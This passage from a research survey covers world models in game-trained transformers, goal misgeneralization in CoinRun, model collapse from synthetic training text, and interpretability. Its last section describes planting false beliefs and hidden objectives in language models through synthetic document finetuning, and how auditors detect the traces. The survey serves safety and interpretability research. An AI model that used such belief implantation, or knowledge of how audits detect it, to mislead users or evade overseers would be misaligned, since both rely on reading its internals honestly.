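| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% | 34.7% | 70.8% |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% | – | 43.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% | – | 29.0% |
| All | 5.6% | under 0.1% | 28.1% | 5.2% |

With all the data, the model trained on random games did far better than the one trained on championship games. With 20,000 games each, championship games gave better results for all seven kinds of model. The full championship set, about 120,000 games after some were set aside for testing, gave about half the one-move error of 2 million random games. Random games gave better results only once their number reached somewhere between 2 million and the full set of roughly 20 million.

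Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on games from its own dataset, so the reversal doesn't show that models learn the rules better from championship games. Expert players repeat familiar openings and avoid bad moves, so a new championship game probably resembles the training games. Two random games usually diverge within a few moves, so the model trained on random games had a harder test.

The detour test is fairer in this respect because it tests both models on unusual positions, but its results could still reflect the difference in the number of training games. To separate the effect of quantity from that of game type, researchers would have to train one model on random games and another on an equal number of championship games, then test each model on both kinds.

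*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested chess models against opponents that always moved legally, and counted the games in which the model eventually made an illegal move. Against an opponent that moved at random, models trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of games, compared with 82% for models trained on 500,000 high-quality games. More data lowered both figures, to 67% with 10 million random games and to 11% with 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

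In chess, then, the human games seemed better, even when the number of games was equal. But each test game started with ten moves from the model's own training data, which again favoured the human games. Balogh and Jelasity therefore repeated the test from unfamiliar positions, using their strongest opponent, which picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. The Lichess model's failure rate rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 random opening moves, and to 86% after 60. They conclude that the model had looked sound because it tended to bring games back to familiar positions.

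Even 86% is lower than the 97% for the model trained on 10 million random games. That model started from the kind of openings it was trained on. The Lichess model had more training data, and a game already 60 moves old probably leaves less time for mistakes. Still, the chess results give little evidence that random games are better in general.

Balogh and Jelasity also show that a probe can read the board from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that representation to choose its moves. In most of the chess models, the direction in the activations that would correct the probe's reading was almost perpendicular to the direction that would correct the next move. However, they probed only the last layer, while the Othello interventions began in earlier layers.

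### An accurate map and illegal turns

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, which contained impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the model had not learned the map of Manhattan. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's activations and found that it had learned the map.

The researchers gave each intersection a direction in the model's activations, and could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move would reach the destination from there in at least one case. When they inserted an intersection's direction and then a legal turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets,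 and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

The illegal turns came mainly from superposition. The model stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, interference can make the wrong intersection the most active, and the model then assigns higher probability to turns that are legal at that intersection. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors.

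The signal was weakest in situations that the training data almost never contained. The random walks used for training covered the streets well but included few long journeys. Training routes started a median of 9 moves from their destination, while routes in the map test started 32 moves away. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test.

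This also means that a model can get a low compression score even if it always knows where the taxi is. Suppose it wrongly rejects one turn in a thousand, independently of the others, and the 30 continuations average 30 turns. The chance of accepting all 900 turns is $0.999^{900} \approx 0.41$, so the model would fail most pairs. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed, both sequences led to the correct shared intersection inside the model. Moving the destination further away, which lengthens the continuations, lowered compression from 0.983 to 0.167.

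Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes looked much closer to the real one. But the model's mistakes aren't random, because it confuses particular intersections in particular circumstances. The model could therefore have an accurate internal map even if the map reconstructed from its routes is badly distorted.

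Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so confusing two of them often does no harm. The model would make more errors if the overlaps were arbitrary. This arrangement probably arises because the training task rewards predicting the next turn, not knowing the location. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in Othello. They fine-tuned models on small datasets whose labels depended only on the board, then checked how the models labeled new games. The models tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, even when the discs were arranged differently.

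### Interpretable features and the number of levels

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent's network can represent an object correctly while the agent pursues something else. Researchers often use CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, to study reinforcement learning. The agent has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level.

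In 2020, interpretability researchers analysed a network trained on CoinRun. The network takes one small image at a time as input and produces a *policy*, which gives a probability for each action, and a *value*, which estimates its chance of success. The researchers calculated how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered the value, then grouped the results into a few directions. Some of these clearly corresponded to objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

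They tested this interpretation by editing the weights so that later layers could no longer receive the buzzsaw direction. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures barely changed. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. But the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when they were completely invisible, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them.

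The team found such clear features only after training on many levels. This led to their *diversity hypothesis*, which applies separately to each level of abstraction, such as small visual patterns or whole objects. If the training data varies enough at one of these levels, the network should usually develop features there that people can interpret, and otherwise it should not. They trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then scored eight features per agent, according to whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table averages the scores and the success rates on new levels:

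| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretability and performance on new levels both rose with the number of training levels, but not at the same rate. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, performance improved while the features became no clearer. The features still improved considerably between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, when performance was already near its limit.

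The scoring was subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The scorers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The team also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The researchers considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

The effect of the number of training levels on performance is better established. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

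In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, as in many older video-game benchmarks. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. A high training score on a fixed sequence can therefore come mostly from memorization.

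### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun levels vary in layout, but the coin is always at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they had learned to move right, so they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

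An agent moving right sometimes hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent collected a coin that had been moved in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped right collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin. The value was high near the wall at the end of the level, and seeing a coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it every time it got there, even though the value had been highest just before the wall.

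This complicates the 2020 analysis, which had found a coin feature that raised the network's value estimate. The published network from that analysis also ignored coins that had been moved. With coins in random places, its coin feature was no longer clearly separate, and coins appeared in several features alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground. The 2020 team had already noted a possible reason: if a coin and a long wall always appear together, a network can attribute value to either or both without changing its predictions in training.

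The result is compatible with the diversity hypothesis, which concerns diversity at a particular level of abstraction. The levels varied enough for the network to distinguish a buzzsaw from an enemy, but not enough for it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The result also shows that a feature can look interpretable on the training distribution but give the wrong idea of what the agent will do outside it.

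*Facts in Stats* (2025) later tested related ideas in language models. It froze the internal layers of models trained on facts set in templates, and retrained only the output layer. Features learned from diverse data still worked when the output layer was retrained on only low-diversity data. Training the internal layers on low-diversity data damaged the features, and continuing to train the whole model on such data made good features worse. These results support a link between diversity and useful features, but the paper didn't measure whether people can interpret those features.

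### What the generator has to vary

Training on more levels of the same kind can't teach an agent to pursue the coin, because moving right earns the same reward as pursuing the coin in all of them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. An agent that only moves right would lose reward in only about 1% of all levels if it still hit about half of the randomly placed coins, and this was apparently enough to change what it learned.

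In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Langosco et al., 2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Training in mazes required more variation. Agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on that location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

Some variation in the training games makes little difference to a model's important internal features. Chawla and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of Othello and variants with altered rules, such as one that deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The models used largely the same internal representation of the board for both games in a mixture. Steering predictions in one game with a probe trained on the other worked almost as well as using that game's own probe. The models still learned to represent the board because every game required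 them to track it.

Training data must vary the relation between the intended feature and anything else that predicts the reward or the next move. In Manhattan, that means including wrong turns and long journeys. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy, and the agents kept doing it when keys were plentiful and many were useless. Varying the ratio of keys to chests in the generated levels would have exposed the difference between collecting keys and opening chests.

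The designer also has to decide which feature the model should learn. In another maze experiment, the goal during training was always a yellow diagonal line. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and traced the preference to how the agents learned to detect the goal. Colour and shape predicted the reward equally well in training, so either choice is consistent with the training data. To teach agents to follow shape, the designer would have to include levels where red lines bring a reward or yellow gems don't.

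## Language models trained on text written by language models

The designer of a game with generated levels can choose what varies between them. When a language model writes the training text, the variety depends on what that model tends to write, so anything it writes too rarely becomes scarcer in the next model's training data.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines *model collapse* as a process in which repeated training on model output first removes rare cases and then narrows the output until it barely resembles the original data. Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a phrase appears once in a corpus of a million phrases, and each new model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. A new corpus of the same size has about a 37% chance of leaving the phrase out, and no later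 model can then recover it. The chance that the phrase has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations. Real models lose more, because they can't represent every distribution exactly and training doesn't find the best possible weights.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and then trained later generations on the output of earlier ones. Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they kept 10% of it and trained for longer. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, and this probably added to the loss of variety in the text.

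In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that real training sets grow over time, whereas most collapse experiments throw the old data away. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The size of the training set didn't explain the difference, because an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still raised the loss, though more slowly. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

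They also proved a version of this for linear models. If fitting one batch of noisy data causes an error of $c$, the error after $n$ generations grows roughly as follows:

| Training data | Error after $n$ generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| New batch replaces the old | $c\,n$ | $100c$ |
| All synthetic, but $n$ times as much | $c\,(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)$ | $5.2c$ |
| New batch joins all earlier data | at most $c\,(1+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2})$ | $1.6c$ |

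In the last row, the newest batch makes up only $1/n$ of the data, so its noise moves the model $1/n$ as far and adds $1/n^2$ as much squared error. The total squared error never exceeds about $1.65c$.

Rare cases can be lost even when the average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on an accumulating set of face pictures, the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

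Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two groups disagreed about a graph in which an image generator's error doubled and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other did not because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation experiments, considers the catastrophic predictions unrealistic but the loss of rare cases a real threat. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work that found collapse even with mixed data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data.

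Grammatical complexity may be a better predictor than rarity of which linguistic features disappear. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) repeatedly trained five models on their own output. After ten rounds, GPT-2 used 92% fewer question marks and 56% fewer passives, but more than twice as many connectives such as "however". Across the five models, a feature's decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with its rated complexity and 0.23 with its rarity. Training on human text produced no such pattern. Some of the ratings are debatable. Liu rated irregular past-tense verbs as more complex than regular ones, for example, but the correlation with complexity remained significant without that distinction.

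If a model stops writing questions, its output doesn't show whether it has lost its features for questions or still has them and uses them less.

### Two lineages over five generations

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, examined the activations of models trained in this way. They started from two open models, Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and trained two lineages from each for five generations:

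- **Synthetic lineage.** The current model writes about 5.1 million tokens, starting each passage from nothing but a start marker, and then trains on them.
- **Real lineage.** The model trains on the same amount of fresh text from the Pile, a large public text collection, with the same settings.

They sampled from the models' full probabilities, so the narrowing didn't come from a preference for likely words during generation.

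By generation five, the synthetic lineage's perplexity on held-out real text was 2.13 times that of the control (the real lineage) for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Pythia's control also got worse, from 23.2 to about 30, so the Pythia ratio would be about 2.8 if measured against the original model.

Gupte and colleagues then took SAEs trained on the original models and applied them unchanged to every later generation. They also fine-tuned a copy of the SAEs on the activations of each later model. They report most results as the gap between the two lineages at the same generation. They measured reconstruction on ordinary web text, so the results concern how the models process natural inputs after training on artificial ones.

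On Pythia, the frozen SAEs did steadily worse on the synthetic lineage than on the real one, in both reconstruction and sparsity. This happened with three SAE designs and with dictionaries of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 units, the largest of which did worst. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap.

### Why an old SAE stops fitting

Gupte and colleagues explain this with a linear autoencoder, a simpler relative of the SAE that keeps only the directions in which activations vary most.

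Imagine activations on a map, with a variance of 9 from east to west and 1 from north to south. An autoencoder that can keep one direction keeps east–west, and its average squared error is 1. Now suppose further training turns the whole pattern by 30 degrees. The frozen autoencoder still keeps east–west, and its error becomes

$$9\sin^2 30^\circ + 1\cos^2 30^\circ = 2.25 + 0.75 = 3 .$$

An autoencoder fitted to the new pattern has an error of 1 again, so using the stale dictionary adds 2 to the error. If the variances had grown to 12 and 2 along the original directions, both autoencoders would have an error of 2. An old dictionary therefore becomes stale when the important directions move, but not when the activations only get larger.

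Training on real text can also move these directions. In the linear model, refitting the dictionary reduces the gap by exactly the extra error that outdated directions cause in the synthetic lineage minus the extra error they cause in the real one. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap in the experiments, so most of it probably came from outdated dictionary directions rather than from activations that had become harder to reconstruct.

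### Same plane, different axes

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual units still mean what they did. Suppose an autoencoder describes texts with two numbers. The first is 1 for French and −1 for English, and the second is 1 for formal and −1 for informal. Now turn the two axes by 45 degrees within their plane:

| Text | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| French, formal | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
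| French, informal | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| English, formal | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| English, informal | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

Either pair of axes describes the four points perfectly, so the reconstruction error is the same. But the first original axis alone identified the language. On the first rotated axis, informal French and formal English are both at 0, so a probe with a single cutoff on that axis gets at most three of the four texts right. A probe that uses both axes can subtract the second value from the first, which gives 1.41 for French and −1.41 for English and identifies the language correctly for all four texts.

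In general, if the columns of $W$ are the autoencoder's directions and $Q$ is any rotation, the new directions are $WQ$ and the reconstruction uses

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top ,$$

which is unchanged.

An SAE has less freedom than this because it has to keep most of its units off, but it may still not recover the original features. If each half of each axis had its own unit, each text would activate two units with the original axes and only one with the rotated axes. Sparsity would then favour a unit for "formal French" over separate units for "French" and "formal".

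Gupte and colleagues tested for this kind of spreading with 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language, its topic or the profession of the person it describes. They trained probes on the one, two or five most informative SAE units, and on all the units together. In Pythia, probes on a few units became less accurate over the generations relative to the control. Single-unit probes lost the most accuracy, and fine-tuning the SAE didn't solve the problem. Probes on all the units lost little or no accuracy, so the information was still there, but a single unit for French, for example, would be a less reliable sign that a text is in French.

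The rotation argument shows that a rotation can cause this, but not that one did in Pythia. Gupte and colleagues adapted the old SAE at each generation instead of training a new one from scratch, so a new SAE might find more concentrated features in the same model.

### Differences between models and layers

Gemma's results depended on the layer. With frozen SAEs, reconstruction was barely worse at layer 5, moderately worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the difference at all three. Gupte and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that early layers mostly track properties of individual tokens, which differ little between human and synthetic text, while later layers represent meaning and context.

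In Gemma, probes on a few units degraded most consistently at layer 12, which wasn't the layer with the worst reconstruction. Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage. The results at layer 19 fluctuated without a trend. The Gemma results therefore don't confirm the lasting loss of concentrated features seen in Pythia.

Tests that switch off SAE units also gave mixed results. In one, the researchers trained a probe to recognise professions from biased examples, such as male professors and female nurses, then switched off the units most closely linked to gender to see whether the probe recognised professions better. This worked less well in the synthetic lineages of both models, and fine-tuning the SAE didn't reliably help. In a second test, they switched off the units for one class and checked whether the probes for other classes were unaffected. This test showed no consistent damage in either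 model.

Gemma was trained at a lower learning rate and in a number format that can round very small weight changes to zero, so its weights may have moved less for reasons unrelated to its size. The results therefore don't establish that larger models resist the effect. Each lineage also had only one training run, and the error bars cover only the fine-tuning of the SAEs.

By the end, the synthetic lineages were also much worse language models than their controls. Some of the change in their features might occur in any model that got this much worse. A third lineage, trained on corrupted human text until its perplexity matched that of the synthetic lineages, would help separate the effect of synthetic text from the effect of being a worse model.

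The training text was also extreme, in that it was entirely synthetic, had no human source document and wasn't filtered. Filtering can matter. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the models' own output for ten generations. The text's compositionality, meaning how regularly its parts combine to give the meaning of the whole, rose at first and then fell. Selecting text by its usefulness for a task prevented the fall, while random selection didn't.

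*FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's own output, which would match the SAE more closely to the model. But when each model in a series is trained on text from the one before, that output also loses rare cases, so the SAE could miss rare features.

### How realistic synthetic corpora affect performance

Developers usually have a model rewrite human documents once, then mix the output with web text. Models trained on this mix perform much better than the collapse experiments would suggest.

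Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on unfiltered web text. With a large data budget, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training on textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss. The best share of textbook-style text was often under 5% for small models and data budgets, while the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%.

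The researchers consider this mixed evidence on model collapse. Rephrased text caused no decline at the scales they studied, but textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that collapse research predicts. The experiments covered only one round of training, so they can't show what would happen over several generations.

The mixtures did better than web text, even though web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to those of the test sets, so similarity to the test data didn't explain the gains. Rephrasings from an 8-billion-parameter model were more useful than those from a 3-billion-parameter model, but those from a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's and sometimes worse.

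Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had a small model rewrite web pages in four formats. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks:

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
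| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Compared with the best web dataset, which scored 13.77, only the maths problems were good enough to use alone. But the rewritten pages came from a different web dataset, which scored 11.82, and all four formats beat that score without any web text mixed in, so the conclusion again changes when the control matches the source material.

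Niklaus and colleagues' mixtures worked best with 60 to 80% synthetic text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The two groups' different measures may partly explain the gap. Kang and colleagues measured loss on many kinds of text, while several of Niklaus and colleagues' benchmarks ask questions about facts or passages, as the synthetic pages do. The table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need to distinguish better training data from data that resembles the test. The same problem arose in testing CutMix networks on shuffled and partly covered images.

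Variety in the generated text mattered more than correct formatting. One generator followed the maths format perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same text. Another included a complete solution only 68% of the time but rarely repeated an opening, and models trained on its text scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues call this repetition "template collapse", and it can happen in a single round of generation.

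*BeyondWeb* reports that a mixture of 40% synthetic and 60% web text raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 7.1 points over web text alone. With the mixture, the model needed 23 billion tokens to match the score it reached with 180 billion tokens of web text. DatologyAI, which ran the study and sells data curation, rewrote carefully selected pages but compared the result with lightly filtered ones, so some of the gain probably comes from the selection.

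Training on rewritten texts can also help a model learn facts. In an experiment from the technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model trained on repeated factual texts scored 59.5 on a test of Wikipedia knowledge. Adding rewritten versions of the texts raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding both rewrites and questions raised it by 6.9.

### What rewriting does to stored facts

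None of these studies of realistic corpora measured internal features. Lower loss and higher scores don't show whether a model trained on rephrased text has the same features as one trained on web text, whether its features overlap more, or whether an SAE works equally well on both. Niklaus and colleagues have released 486 billion tokens of rewritten text, so researchers could train matched models and repeat Gupte and colleagues' tests on them.

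The closest evidence about internal features comes from a more artificial experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. With one fixed biography per person, the models memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about the second half. Accuracy improved greatly when the training data included several differently worded biographies of each person or shuffled the sentences.

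Probes helped explain why. A nearly linear probe could read a person's facts from the activations at the person's name after training on varied biographies, but training on fixed biographies left the facts spread over the other words of the text. In a fixed biography, the employer always follows the same birth date, birthplace and university, so a model can predict it from all of them together, whereas a question gives only the name.

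Varying the biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one biography. The variety therefore seems to have changed how the models stored facts in general. Shuffling sentences or using different templates also helped, so the variety didn't have to come from a language model. Synthetic document finetuning, which presents a chosen fact in many model-written documents, may benefit from the same effect.

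Rewriting the biographies made facts easier to find at one position in the text, while training Pythia on its own output spread information over more SAE units. The two studies measured different things, but the variety of their training data could also matter. The rewritten biographies expressed the same facts in more ways, whereas Pythia's output probably became less varied with each generation. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had at most 682 million parameters and learned from little except biographies, so it is unclear how much rewriting changes the way facts are stored in a model trained on the whole web, where well-known facts already appear in many wordings.

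## Interpretability tools tested on models trained with synthetic documents

Training a model on varied wordings of a fact makes the fact easier for the model to use, whether or not the fact is true. Researchers use this to plant false facts and odd habits in language models, then test whether interpretability tools can find them. But the synthetic training text may change the model's internals in ways that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one acquired naturally, so a tool that passes the test could still fail on a released model.

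### Why researchers plant behaviours

Researchers choose the behaviour they train into a model organism, so they can check an interpretability tool against the right answer, as they can with a toy network whose features are known. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which teams tried to identify a model's hidden objective. They succeeded, partly by inspecting SAE features.

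Researchers usually create these models by *narrow finetuning*, which means further training a finished chat model on data almost entirely about the chosen behaviour. The data may be chat transcripts in which the assistant shows the behaviour or, in synthetic document finetuning, model-written documents that present the behaviour as fact.

### From a list of facts to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, one fact at a time. One of them was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They made the training documents for each fact as follows:

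1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could mention these details, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
3. Have it suggest specific documents of each kind.
4. Have it write the documents in full.
5. Have it criticise and revise each one.

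This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per false fact. Implanting a fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Variety helped, as it had with the invented biographies. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from more distinct prompts, answers to direct questions barely changed, but the model became much better at applying the fact in related tasks.

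Training on synthetic documents alone made the models bring up the false fact in unsuitable places. A model trained on a false story about a drug for the disease ALS might mention the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by starting every synthetic document with the same short tag, which they did not train the model to predict. The model then learned to write about the false fact mainly after the tag, which never appears in normal conversations. The finished models still mentioned the planted topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

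### How firmly the facts hold

To test whether the models did more than repeat the false facts, Slocum and colleagues gave them tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models finetuned on the documents generally used the false fact in these tasks, as did models that were given the fact in their prompt instead.

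Prompted models often dropped the false fact when another model argued against it over four turns, or when an instruction warned them that they had just learned something false. Finetuned models mostly kept it. Letting a finetuned reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. However, finetuned models gave up blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, much more easily.

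They also trained a probe on the model's activations to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. The probe classified most of the planted facts as true, and the real facts those had replaced as false. By this measure, the model represented the planted facts much like real ones.

Slocum and colleagues got a different result from a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 topics they hadn't trained it on. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to tell true statements from false ones, and tested it on the remaining topic. Because the true facts also came from synthetic documents, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which topics had appeared in such documents. It still identified most of the planted falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones, which were false accounts of recent events.

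An SAE suggested that the probe was using some features associated with hypothetical scenarios and others associated with how normal or expected a statement was. The model may have come to represent the synthetic documents' contents as abnormal because the documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text did. This wording also exposed the planted facts without any access to activations, since finetuned models often named them when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. An auditor who found a planted fact this way would be exploiting the document generator's writing style, which a naturally acquired behaviour wouldn't share.

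### Documents the model can recognise as synthetic

Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model how likely the synthetic documents were to have been written by a language model, and it rated those on many topics as highly synthetic. After training on documents about a planted topic, the model rated documents on that topic as more realistic than before, in some cases more realistic than actual web pages.

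Slocum and colleagues also tested stronger warnings. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. In another version, the notice also pointed out which parts were false. These warnings weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods but barely affected its belief in more plausible ones. The model could recognise the warnings when asked about them, so it either didn't use this ability during training or learned the false claims anyway.

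Slocum and colleagues did prevent the model from learning the false facts when they trained it on chats whose instructions listed those facts and told it to pretend they were true. Without those instructions, the model went back to the real facts. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

Making a set of poor documents look more authentic also helped little. Revising them to be more consistent with the false story, or to state it more directly, helped much more. So obviously artificial text, like obviously artificial images, can still teach a model something that it applies to natural inputs.

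### Reading the topic from unrelated text

The marks that synthetic documents leave in the activations can be easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this by running a model before and after finetuning on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original activations in a middle layer from the finetuned ones, and averaged the result over all the passages:

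$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of passage $i$, and $N$ is 10,000.

Averaging over many passages isolates the change that finetuning makes on every passage. Suppose finetuning on cake documents always adds 0.3 in a "baking" direction, while other changes in that direction vary randomly between passages with a standard deviation of 3. In a single passage, the random changes would hide the baking signal. Averaged over 10,000 passages, they shrink to about $3/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.03$, a tenth of the baking signal.

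Minder and colleagues then turned this average into words in three ways. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, in this case the average, and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Patchscope* inserts the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which word it produces. *Steering* adds a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it writes. When they steered a model trained on synthetic documents about cake baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing something resembling a cake recipe.

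They tested 33 model organisms, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents. Depending on the kind of organism and model, between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning topic. They also gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what the finetuning had been about. A separate model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that it had found the broad topic:

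| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Every document in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Minder and colleagues consider this a form of overfitting. To test the idea, they removed the change in the direction of $\bar\delta$ and left the rest of the finetuned activations alone:

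$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$. With this change, all three models tested predicted the synthetic documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. The third model's result on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing its activations in almost any direction did some harm.

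If a constant topic causes the trace, adding other topics should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web pages to the 40,000 synthetic documents. Even one web page for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. In one model, however, the trace disappeared at the smallest amount of mixing, and that model also learned the false facts less well.

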